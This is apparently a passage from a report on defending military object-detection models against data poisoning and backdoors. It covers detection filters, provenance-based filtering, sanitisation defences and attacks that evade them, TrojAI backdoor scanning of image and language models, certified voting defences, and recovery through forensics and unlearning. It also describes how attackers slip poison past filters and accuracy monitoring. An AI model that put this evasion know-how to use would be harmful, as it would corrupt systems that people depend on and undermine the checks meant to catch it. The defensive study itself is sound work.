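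5. Flag the picture if that slice lies beyond a chosen point on the curve. The researchers suggest the 95th percentile or higher.

A threshold at the 95th percentile of slices doesn't mean that the method flags 5 per cent of clean pictures, because each picture contains 87,616 overlapping slices and one bad slice is enough to flag it.

The researchers tested AutoDetect on COCO and VOC2007, two collections of everyday pictures, and on their own pictures of military vehicles. Each picture appeared twice, once clean and once with a 25-pixel patch, so half of the test set was poisoned. They reported the AUROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen poisoned picture a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

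| Method | COCO | Military vehicles | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| PAD, which locates patches in pictures | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM, designed for spotting factory defects | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| TRACE, which examines a trained model's responses | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |

The TRACE figures come from its own developers. Three more methods from factory inspection did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because street scenes vary much more than photographs of factory parts.

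AutoDetect needs little clean data from the dataset under inspection. For the military vehicles it used 99 pictures, which a person could check in an afternoon. Its main weakness is small patches. With the standard slice size, the AUROC on COCO fell to 0.527 for a 15-pixel patch and 0.503 for a 10-pixel one. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, yet in their attack tests a 10-pixel square gave the best result against YOLOv10 at a 30 per cent poisoning rate. The false labels may account for most of that result, but AutoDetect can't detect false labels because it checks only the pictures, so it would pass an unmarked tank labelled "truck".

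The researchers expect the filter to do badly against poison that isn't a patch. They also haven't yet trained a vehicle detector on the filtered data, so it's unclear whether the filter removes enough poison to stop an attack.

### A hundred poisoned frames in a million

An AUROC doesn't reflect how rare poison is in a real archive, where, as in the earlier example of five million frames, most alarms are false. Suppose an archive holds a million frames, 100 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90 per cent of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones:

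poisoned frames flagged: 0.90 × 100 = 90

clean frames flagged: 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995

total flagged: 50,085.

Only about one in 556 flagged frames is poisoned. On a test set of 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pictures, the same detector would flag 50 clean pictures and 900 poisoned ones, so about 95 per cent of the flagged pictures would be poisoned.

These invented rates are not far from AutoDetect's, which classified 95 per cent of pictures correctly on VOC2007. Half of the test set was poisoned, so the share of poisoned pictures it missed and the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged add up to about 10 percentage points. The published figures don't show how those points divide, although the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged would matter a great deal to an army with a million frames.

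A single alarm is almost worthless as evidence of an attack, but the army can still use the flagged frames as a list for people to check. Checking all 50,085 at ten seconds each would take 139 hours, against nearly 2,800 hours for the whole archive. The check seems worthwhile if the poison is a patch or a plainly false label, but not if it is clean-label poison.

An army could also delete every flagged frame without reviewing it. It would lose 5 per cent of its data and leave ten poisoned frames, quite possibly too few to plant a backdoor. But the wrongly flagged frames will tend to be unusual ones, such as those showing a rare vehicle or a tank in snow, which armed forces most need to keep. Some filters discard even more data. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) notes that *spectral signatures*, a standard method, always discards the 15 per cent of examples that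 look most anomalous. It would remove 150,000 frames from a million even if none were poisoned.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two had the same error rates and their errors were independent, both would flag the same 81 poisoned frames and about 2,500 clean ones. In practice, an unusual but clean frame will often trigger both.

### Filtering by source

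Poison that is hard to spot in one picture may show up in a group. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed grouping the data by a trusted item in their provenance records, such as the camera or the user account. The defender trains one model on all the data and another without one source's data, then compares them on trusted test data. If the second model does better, the defender drops that source and tests the next.

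Earlier methods tested examples one at a time. Testing whole sources makes the effect of the poison easier to see and needs far fewer training runs. An archive with 200 labellers would need roughly 200 runs instead of millions, though training a large model 200 times would still be expensive.

The researchers also devised a version for armies with no trusted data. It splits every source's data at random between training and evaluation, and removes the suspected source from both halves before comparing the models. A small simulation shows why the source has to be removed from both halves. They mixed 200 honest points with 30 poisoned ones, which shifted the model's boundary from near its true position of 0 to 2.84. Removing the poison from the training half alone moved the boundary back to −0.20 but lowered the measured accuracy from 82 to 78 per cent, because the poisoned points in the evaluation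 half now counted as errors. Removing the poison from both halves raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

The method has a serious gap for military use because Baracaldo and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy. A good backdoor leaves accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged, so dropping the poisoned source would not improve accuracy and the defender would keep it. Their simulated devices also supplied either entirely clean or entirely poisoned data, whereas a careful insider would label most pictures correctly.

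The defender also has to choose the right grouping. If one labelling firm is corrupt, sorting by camera spreads its false labels thinly over every group. In the earlier example of the spoofed port, dropping a single flight would leave 19 others with the same false positions in the evaluation data, so the developer would do better to group flights by date or area. The method assumes that the attacker can't compromise every source, which is reasonable for a large coalition but less so for an army that buys all its labels from one contractor.

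Signed manifests now make the necessary records easier to trust. For pictures collected from the web, which have poor records, the NSA guidance suggests a cruder rule of accepting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but the rule would also exclude most rare pictures.

### Sanitisation and the attacks that beat it

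Sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. A simple filter computes the centre μ of each class and scores every example x with label y by its distance from that centre,

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖,

then discards the examples with the highest scores, perhaps 5 per cent of each class. The reasoning is that poison has to differ from clean data to have any effect.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters for removing poisoned data. Each used a different measure of an example: its distance from the class centre, its position along the line between two class centres, how badly a first model fitted it, how far it departed from the main patterns in the data, or its distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour. The filters stopped older attacks, which took no account of defences, but the paper's three new attacks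 got past them. Adding 3 per cent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 per cent and a film-review classifier's from 12 to 29 per cent.

The attacks evaded the filters in two ways. Poisoned points placed close together can pass a filter that measures the distance to each point's fifth-nearest neighbour, since every point in a tight cluster of six has five others nearby. For filters that depend on class centres, the researchers searched for the most damaging points that still fell within the filter's threshold. The filter also computes its centres from the poisoned data, so the attacker can shift them slightly.

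These strong attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the filter, and their targets were simple linear models that classify text. An enemy working from a stolen archive would know less, and would find it harder to calculate how to steer a vehicle detector. Removing near-duplicates, which the NSA guidance recommends for other reasons, might also weaken an attack that relies on tight clusters, at least until the attacker learned to vary the copies. Despite these differences, testing a filter only against attackers who don't know about it gives little evidence of how well it would stop attackers who do.

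Recent results from screening data for poison are mixed. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, all of them mathematics questions and answers. Three anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge screened the data. In most settings they found none of the poison, because it read like ordinary training material.

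*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a pattern that recurs often enough to teach the model, which a poisoner can't easily do without, rather than relying on whether individual samples look suspicious. One such pattern is the same phrase appearing in the captions of pictures that have little in common. TraceGuard ranks every picture and caption on six measures of this kind and removes those that come near the top of several rankings. Over 19 attack set-ups, it removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poison and 5.4 per cent of the clean data. In 13 of the 19, the attack then succeeded no more than 1 per cent of the time. But TraceGuard sometimes failed when the attacker knew how it worked, and it removed data from collections that contained no poison. It also needs text to compare with the pictures, and a one-word label such as "truck" provides very little.

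At those average rates, TraceGuard would flag 98 of the 100 poisoned frames in the million-frame archive and about 54,000 clean ones. A high removal rate can mislead, though, because an attack's success depends on how much poison remains. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter that usually removed over 98 per cent of the poison from a set of spoken commands. In one test, removing 99 per cent left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply. A filter this effective would defeat an attacker with 250 poisoned examples but might not defeat one with 5,000.

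### Scanning the finished model

An army that buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, therefore spent several years on ways to find backdoors in the model itself, in a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes how evaluators built collections of clean and poisoned models and had research teams' detectors classify them without revealing which were poisoned. The collections included image classifiers, object detectors, language models and simulated robots. One robot learned to drive at an obstacle whenever other vehicles moved beside or behind it in formation, a trigger that searching images for patches would not reveal.

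Two approaches performed best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the defender has a reference set of similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion searches, for each class, for a small change that makes the model assign many different pictures to that class. If a tiny patch makes the model label almost any picture a "civilian car", while every other class needs a much bigger change, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than weight analysis, but it was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew.

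Another advantage of trigger inversion is that an analyst can look at the reconstructed trigger. Reese and colleagues describe a competition in which one team's software reconstructed triggers from an image classifier. When 100 people tried to identify them from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, 92 per cent recognised a clownfish patch and 82 per cent a smiley face. The four triggers that changed the texture of the whole picture were much harder to recognise, with results ranging from 5 per cent for wood grain and elephant skin to 27 per cent for jellybeans.

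False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models also have weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a scanner can mistake that shortcut for a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these "natural trojans". For an army, the distinction may matter less than it seems, because if green netting makes a detector miss tanks, the enemy can exploit the flaw and the model needs fixing whether or not anybody planted it. The distinction does matter a great deal when investigating whether a contractor has a spy.

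False alarms are also easier to handle when scanning models than when scanning a picture archive, because there are fewer items to check. If an army buys 200 models and one has a backdoor, a scanner with the same 90 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about 11, few enough for a team to spend weeks examining each.

A scanner that did well in the programme might not work on a new military model. Detectors tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and changes in those models' training settings, such as the learning rate, could make them less reliable. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text unless they were heavily adapted. To use weight analysis with confidence, an army might have to train dozens of clean and poisoned copies of its own model for comparison.

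An attacker can also settle for a weaker backdoor. A trigger that works half the time may be enough if the enemy can paint it on every tank. When the evaluators tested question-answering models whose triggers worked only part of the time, most scanners did nearly as well as before, with a median fall in AUROC of less than 0.05. In a later round on large language models, four scanners had separated clean from poisoned models perfectly, but some of them did much worse against less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. That comparison covered only 12 models, so its results are tentative.

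Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they call traditional detection methods obsolete. Detection seems more promising for the small recognition models that run on drones, although a clean scan doesn't prove that a model is free of poison.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A certified defence limits how much a given number of poisoned examples can do, whatever they look like, without trying to find them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the basic design. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups based on the example's own contents. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the k models vote on every new picture.

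An example that an attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change the vote of only one model. Suppose 50 models look at a vehicle, and 38 vote "tank" and 12 vote "truck". Each model that the attacker turns takes one vote from "tank" and gives one to "truck", which narrows the gap of 26 by two. Twelve added examples can turn at most 12 models, and the vote is then 26 to 24, so the answer is still "tank". Thirteen could make it 25 to 25, and the outcome would depend on the rule for ties. In general the answer survives

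r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

added or deleted examples, where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it wouldn't, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 12 or 13.

A defender would use the argument in reverse, since the archive may already contain poison. If the models trained on it vote 38 to 12, removing any 12 examples would not have changed the answer. The answer could still be wrong, because 38 models trained on clean data can all make the same mistake.

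Altering a picture counts as two changes because the altered version may land in a different group from the original, so that one group loses an example and another gains one. The guarantee of 12 therefore covers 12 additions but only 6 alterations. Levine and Feizi devised a stronger version of the method for attackers who can change only labels. It assigns pictures to groups without using their labels, and lets every model learn general visual features from all the unlabelled pictures.

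The table shows some of their results. The last column gives the number of changes at which half of the test pictures were still both correctly classified and guaranteed.

| Test | Models | Accuracy | Guaranteed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, any change | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| German road signs, any change | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any change | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
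| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Splitting the data among models lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only a fraction of it. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, each had about 1,000 pictures and was right 56 per cent of the time on its own. Using more models raises the highest possible guarantee, which is half their number, but on CIFAR-10 the models became so inaccurate that the actual guarantee shrank.

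This makes the method unworkable for TNO's 1,456 pictures, which would give each of 50 models only 29 to learn from. It is much more promising for an archive of five million frames, which could give each of a thousand models 5,000. A vote of 800 to 200 would then withstand at least 299 added examples, more than the 250 that were enough to plant backdoors in language models. If attacks need a fixed number of examples, a big archive gives no protection by dilution, but it does give a defender enough data for this kind of vote. The thousand models would probably have to run on the ground rather than on a drone.

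The guarantee also covers backdoors, but only if the trigger would not fool the models without poisoning, a condition stated in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). A painted pattern that also works as an evasion attack would still succeed.

Several ordinary practices would break the guarantee. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, poison in that model reaches every voter. If developers store three edited copies of each frame before dividing the data, one poisoned frame can reach several groups. Video is worse, because a single staged scene can fill hundreds of frames. An army could deal with that by assigning each flight's footage to a single group, and the guarantee's limit would then be measured in poisoned flights instead of frames. The NSA guidance also recommends ensembles because poison may affect only some of the models,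 but it specifies only that the models be distinct, and fifty different designs trained on the same archive would all be exposed to the same poison.

Later work has improved this trade-off somewhat. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each training example in several models. For false labels, *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer groups by accounting for how hard it is to change each model's vote, instead of assuming that one false label is always enough. Further improvement may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting schemes of this kind are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if its conjecture is true.

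Real attacks usually do much less damage than the worst case. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports a test in which an attacker altered 10 per cent of the data used to tune a language model. One attack succeeded 35.7 per cent of the time against a single model and 1.5 per cent against a vote of 20. This is encouraging, but the attack wasn't designed to defeat voting. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own tests and lists attacks tailored to such ensembles as an open problem. The guarantee would hold against those attacks, but any protection beyond it might not.

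The proof covers only models that give one label per picture, which is its biggest limit for armed forces. A detector returns a list of boxes, and 50 detectors may return 50 different lists. To combine them, someone would have to decide when two boxes mark the same vehicle, and what to do when 20 detectors find a vehicle and 30 find nothing. No partition-and-vote guarantee against poisoning seems to exist for object detectors. An army could use one detector to find vehicles and an ensemble to classify them. The guarantee would then cover the labels, but a poisoned detector could still miss a vehicle.

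### Drift or attack?

Inspection continues after a model enters service, when its accuracy may start to fall. According to the NSA guidance, a gradual change is more likely to be drift, and an abrupt, dramatic one is more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want quick and significant effects.

That may describe a criminal who has broken into a company, but it fits badly with someone preparing for a war several years away. The proposal for American covert poisoning recommends slower and smaller alterations to avoid notice. Suppose an army retrains its model every month and investigates if accuracy drops by more than two points between versions. An attacker who lowers accuracy by half a point a month never triggers an investigation, and after a year the model has lost six points. Comparing each version with the first would reveal the loss, but the rule would still classify it as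 drift.

Non-malicious changes to data can also be abrupt. The guidance's examples of drift include a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which would happen all at once. A first snowfall or a new camera could change a vehicle detector's input almost as suddenly.

A backdoor may not change a model's accuracy at all. In the speech experiment, accuracy stayed at about 94.7 per cent while the attack success rate rose sharply, so anyone monitoring only accuracy would have seen neither a gradual nor an abrupt change.

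When a model's performance declines, it helps to know whether the model has been retrained. If nobody has retrained it since it entered service, its weights haven't changed, so new poison can't have caused the decline. The cause must be the new footage or the equipment, unless the enemy has begun to use a trigger planted earlier. If the army does retrain, it can keep a set of trusted old pictures and test every new version on them. Snow in this month's footage doesn't alter last year's pictures, so a new version that does worse on them has learned something harmful from the added data. The harm may be accidental, since models sometimes lose old skills as they adapt to new conditions. But the drop points to a particular month's data, and the army can then retrain without each of that month's sources in turn, as Baracaldo and colleagues proposed.

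## Recovering when poisoned data have got through

An army needs to decide in advance what it will do when it stops trusting a dataset, because some poison will probably get past several good defences. Suppose provenance checks, access rules and inspection each independently stop 80 per cent of attempts. Then 0.8 per cent of attempts get past all three, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 55 per cent. The real chance may be higher, since a bribed labeller can get past both the provenance checks and the access rules. Hershkovitz advises the people responsible for military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will occur and to prepare procedures for working under uncertainty.

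### What to do, in order

The army should first stop automatic retraining and bar anyone from adding, changing or deleting frames. Deleting the suspect frames at once would destroy evidence of who altered them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) advises investigators who have full access to a model to hash and sign its weights and datasets and save its checkpoints. It also advises collecting the evidence most likely to disappear first. On a drone, that is probably the camera frame that the model got wrong, which the next flight's recording may overwrite.

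Next, the army has to find every model trained on the data. The search should include models fine-tuned from those models, and datasets whose labels a suspect model drafted.

The military can return each affected system to an earlier signed model that predates the suspect data. That model may not recognise newer vehicles, so operators need to know its limits before they rely on it.

Meanwhile, developers retrain without the suspect batch. They should start from weights that the batch never influenced, since backdoors can survive fine-tuning.

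Finally, the developers test the new model on pictures that somebody else labelled. If the suspect contractor also labelled the test pictures, a repaired model would be marked wrong for correct answers. Removing a batch can also activate poison in the remaining data. *Hidden Poison*, by Di, Douglas and colleagues, describes an attacker who adds examples that have little effect together, then prompts the developer to remove some of them, which lets the rest work. An enemy with access to two contractors might therefore expose one on purpose, so that removing its data activates the poison in the other's.

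### A contractor under suspicion

Suppose an army has three recognition models, each trained on its own million frames. The army then learns that a contractor that labelled 3 per cent of the frames in each set had employed a foreign agent. The contractor started work in March, and the army last signed a version of each model in February.

| Step | With signed records | Without records |
|---|---|---|
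| Freeze the data | Block 90,000 frames | Block all three million |
| Find the models | Follow the manifests to the three models and anything built on them | Ask developers, who may forget a copy |
| Go back | Restore the February versions | Guess which versions predate the contractor |
| Retrain | Use the other 970,000 frames for each model | Discard or relabel far more than 3 per cent |
| Recheck labels, at a minute each | 1,500 hours | 50,000 hours |

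Invoices might narrow the search. If they showed that the contractor worked only from March to May, when a fifth of the frames arrived, the army would have to recheck 600,000 labels, which would take 10,000 hours.

Discarding the 3 per cent of frames that the contractor labelled may remove most of the pictures of one rare vehicle. The army would do better to relabel those pictures, which it can do safely if it hashed them before sending them out and the hashes still match.

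### Tracing a failure to its training examples

Investigators may start with a failure, such as a tank labelled "civilian car", and no suspect. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, devised a way to work back from one misclassified picture to the training examples responsible:

1. Estimate how forgetting each training example would change the model's final layer.
2. Sort the examples into two groups according to these effects.
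3. Fine-tune a copy of the model to forget one group, then give it the misclassified picture again.
4. Clear the group if the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was.
5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until the method can clear no more.

In symbols, the method clears a group if

ℓ(F⁻(x), y) ≤ ℓ(F(x), y),

where x is the misclassified picture, y the wrong label, F the original model, F⁻ the copy and ℓ the loss. In one test the loss averaged 0.09, roughly equivalent to giving the wrong label a probability of 91 per cent. Forgetting an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02, or about 98 per cent. Forgetting the poisoned group raised it to 6.91, or about 0.1 per cent.

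Shan and colleagues tested the method against six kinds of attack on image and malware classifiers. In every test, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours. Disguising the poison as clean data mostly weakened the attacks. In one case the attack success rate fell from 99.5 to 28.3 per cent, while the share of flagged examples that were poisoned fell only to 95.9 per cent.

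This success seems to come from testing examples in groups, because one poisoned example has little effect alone. Influence functions, an older technique that estimates the effect of each example separately, scored below 69 per cent on both measures in a simple backdoor test. For a dataset of 1.3 million pictures, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

These results may not carry over to a large military archive. The image backdoors in the tests used poison in 10 per cent of the training data, a far higher share than 250 frames in five million. The method also needs the full training set and the exact picture that caused the failure. The researchers did not test it on object detectors.

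The method identifies frames, so the army needs provenance records to link them to people. If it identified 1,000 frames in the earlier example, about 30 should come from the contractor by chance. If 900 did, the case against the contractor would be strong, though an intruder using one of its accounts would leave the same pattern. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al.) offers a similar method for identifying the dishonest participant in shared training.

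Developers can also record tracing data while a model trains. In *Traceprop*, Nautival (2026) did this while fine-tuning a language model with a billion weights, adding only 2.6 per cent to the training time. But this kind of tracing did no better than simpler measures at finding planted backdoors and false labels. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) reports that the examples a method identifies as the cause depend on how investigators define the failure, and that the best definition differs between methods. Investigators should therefore try several definitions before accusing anyone.

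An army that bought its model may have none of this evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that investigators who can see only a model's inputs and outputs have to experiment on a surrogate, which supports much weaker conclusions. The supplier may also update the model without notice, and then nobody can reproduce the failure.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. Even when the defender knew every poisoned example and could use up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training, no method matched retraining across the different attacks.

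The methods did best against indiscriminate poison. With 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures poisoned, the image classifier's accuracy was 69.6 per cent. Continuing to train it on the clean pictures raised this to 86.7 per cent, compared with 89.2 per cent for retraining. Two other methods left the model no more accurate than random guessing. Continued training typically failed against poison aimed at particular pictures, even when it kept the model's general accuracy high.

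Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison moves a model's weights further than the same amount of clean data does, so undoing the change takes more steps. It also seems to move them in a different direction. If clean data push the weights north or south and poison has pushed them east, more clean data won't bring them back. The researchers tested these explanations only on simple linear models, but the second fits the finding that clean data hardly dilute backdoors in language models.

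In later work, *MUBox* (2025) also assumed that the defender had identified all the poison, and found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. When the number of flipped labels to forget rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes a backdoor that stays weak until the developer unlearns certain clean examples. Those examples counteract the trigger, so the attack succeeds more often as the model forgets them.

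*TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) shows how much a repair's success can depend on the set-up. Fine-tuning on clean data removed a simple image backdoor in all 11 runs of a standard benchmark, but in only one of eight runs of the paper's own version, which used a different network and less poison. An army can't assume that a repair that worked on a benchmark will work on its own detector.

The defender will rarely know every poisoned example, and even retraining can fail if some remain in the data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports tests with 1 per cent of the training data manipulated. Retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated examples did not undo the damage, because the new model learned from the other 20 per cent. In a million-frame archive, that would mean removing 8,000 bad frames and missing 2,000. This is a strong argument for removing a suspect contractor's whole batch,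 which is possible only with provenance records.

Unlearning can work even when the defender has found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, refined the technique and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. But the original version was among the eight methods that failed to remove Pawelczyk and colleagues' subtler poison. According to *Hard to Forget* (2021), attackers can also design poison that slows some kinds of unlearning, which would defeat their main purpose of saving time.

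Hershkovitz considers retraining on verified clean data the most reliable remedy and sees unlearning as a way to keep a system working in the meantime. That seems right for large language models, which are very expensive to retrain. A small model that detects vehicles costs much less to retrain, so for most drones unlearning would save little and leave more doubt about whether the poisoning still affects the model.

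### Working with a model in doubt

While the developers retrain, crews may have to keep using the suspect model or an outdated one. A second sensor helps most if the same poison can't affect both models. Suppose a camera model and a radar model each miss 20 tanks in 100, and their errors are independent. In a search, the crew can investigate whatever either model reports, so that it misses only four tanks in 100 but has more false alarms to check. For a decision to fire, it can require both models to agree, although it then finds only 64. Neither rule works as well if the same contractor labelled both datasets, because its false labels could make both models miss the same tanks.

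A second model can serve the same purpose when there is only one sensor, provided that it learned from separate data.

People can check a model's detections, and a person will still recognise a tank with a chequered square on it. But an analyst who sees only those detections won't see the tanks the model missed, so someone also has to look at a random sample of the footage in which it found nothing.

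Crews need practice at this, perhaps in the wargames that Hershkovitz recommends. A useful exercise would mix runs in which the model was wrong with runs in which it was right, without telling crews which was which, and count both the errors they accepted and the correct reports they rejected. An exercise containing only errors would teach crews to ignore the model. No results from such exercises appear to be public, so outsiders cannot judge how well crews distinguish errors from correct reports.

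### Slow fallbacks and false alarms

A fair objection to this approach is that fallbacks are slow. An analyst counting vehicles at a depot can wait an hour for a second opinion, but a crew defending a ship against a missile can't. Fast systems need a fallback already on board, such as an earlier signed model that the crew can select with a switch.

False alarms may do more damage than delay does. In the earlier example of 200 purchased models, a scanner flagged about 11, of which ten were sound. If the army withdrew each for a month, it would lose a combined ten months of service from sound models to remove one bad one. An enemy could also cause a false alarm deliberately by forging evidence against a contractor just before an offensive, which would probably take fewer resources than actual poisoning.

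Repairing every suspect model as a precaution can also reduce accuracy. Xu, Xu and Zhu applied eight repair methods to models that were clean or very nearly so. Seven lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. Having more clean data reduced the loss. One method lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had only 1 per cent of the clean training data, and by 0.28 points with all of it.

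The army can limit these costs by matching its response to the evidence. Freezing the data and checking labels leave the model in service, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify them. Withdrawal makes sense when

p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the model is poisoned, H is the harm that a poisoned model would do if it stayed in service, and C is the cost of working without it. If H is 20 times C, the army should withdraw the model once p exceeds 5 per cent. If H is only twice C, it should wait until p exceeds 50 per cent. These figures will always be rough, but officers can argue about them more sensibly in peacetime than during an attack.

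Spare models would lower C. An army with five labelling contractors could train five extra versions of an important detector, each without a different contractor's frames, and test them in advance. If a contractor fell under suspicion, crews could switch to the version trained without its frames. Training the extra versions would take about five times as much computing as training the detector once, which is feasible for a small model. In a false alarm, crews would then lose a little accuracy instead of the whole system.

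## Sharing training data with allies and contractors

Withdrawing a bad batch is much harder once other organisations have trained on it, because somebody then has to find their models too. Armed forces are still sharing training data with allies and private companies. Supporters say combat footage is scarce and produces much better models. The worry is that each new user could leak the data and each new supplier could introduce poisoned data. Ukraine is the main test of both claims because it has opened combat data to more than a hundred companies during a war.

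### Why developers want combat data

Russian forces fit cages, improvised armour and camouflage to their vehicles, so a model trained on older pictures may not recognise a tank. An article for CEPA, an American think tank, gives this as one reason why Ukraine's constantly updated footage is valuable. Ruslan Prylypko, of the Ukrainian volunteer technology group Aerorozvidka, told CEPA that a company building an interceptor for Shahed attack drones needs thousands of pictures of Shaheds from different angles and has no use for pictures of tanks. Few companies could film Shaheds on that scale themselves. According to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026), foreign allies and companies had sought Ukraine's data before the defence minister announced in March 2026 that allies could use it.

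There is little public evidence of the benefit of sharing training data. The main figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, which reports that a detector trained on combat frames finds 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The detector processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. Without a comparison with a detector trained on other data, we can't tell how much the combat frames helped. The 30 per cent of targets that the detector misses would also make a backdoor harder to notice. If the backdoor made it overlook every vehicle with a certain mark, analysts might blame smoke or trees.

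Developers complain more about the quality of battlefield data than the quantity. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers and military insiders, who consistently said the data varies in usefulness. One of them, who builds drone AI for Ukraine's National Guard under the name "Walrus", said good labels matter far more than a good model.

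Uneven labelling also makes poisoned data harder to find. If honest labellers get 2 per cent of five million labels wrong, the dataset contains 100,000 ordinary mistakes. An inspector who finds a tank labelled "truck" would then have little reason to suspect that another 250 errors were deliberate.

### The Brave1 Dataroom

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, opened its Dataroom in January 2026. Companies use this closed online environment, built on software from the American company Palantir, to train and test models on military data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, the first data were visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including Shahed drones, that service members had collected. The aim is to build interceptors that can find and destroy enemy drones without a pilot.

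*Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reported that only Ukrainian companies could use the Dataroom at first, mainly because the data were so sensitive. By June, more than 100 had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The pictures were taken in different weather, at different times of day and with different sensors. This variety should make the models less likely to fail in fog or at night, but it would not remove a backdoor.

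Every company must first pass a security procedure, which the ministry presents as a way to protect sensitive data. This procedure addresses confidentiality, but the data's integrity depends much more on the service members who supply the pictures, whoever labels them, and the people who run the platform's software.

### Avengers Labs

Avengers Labs, a separate platform run by the defence ministry, holds about five million labelled frames. The team behind it also makes DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle management system, which supplies most of the frames and adds new ones continually. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences and infantry as well as drones.

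Government resolution No. 310 of March 2026 sets the terms of access. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, explains that a company sends the ministry a proposal, which the ministry reviews within 30 days. If the company qualifies, the two sign an access agreement. The company's owners and managers must have no ties to Russia, and the company itself must not own a business there, be under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. These criteria should stop an obvious front company, but they don't cover an ordinary engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

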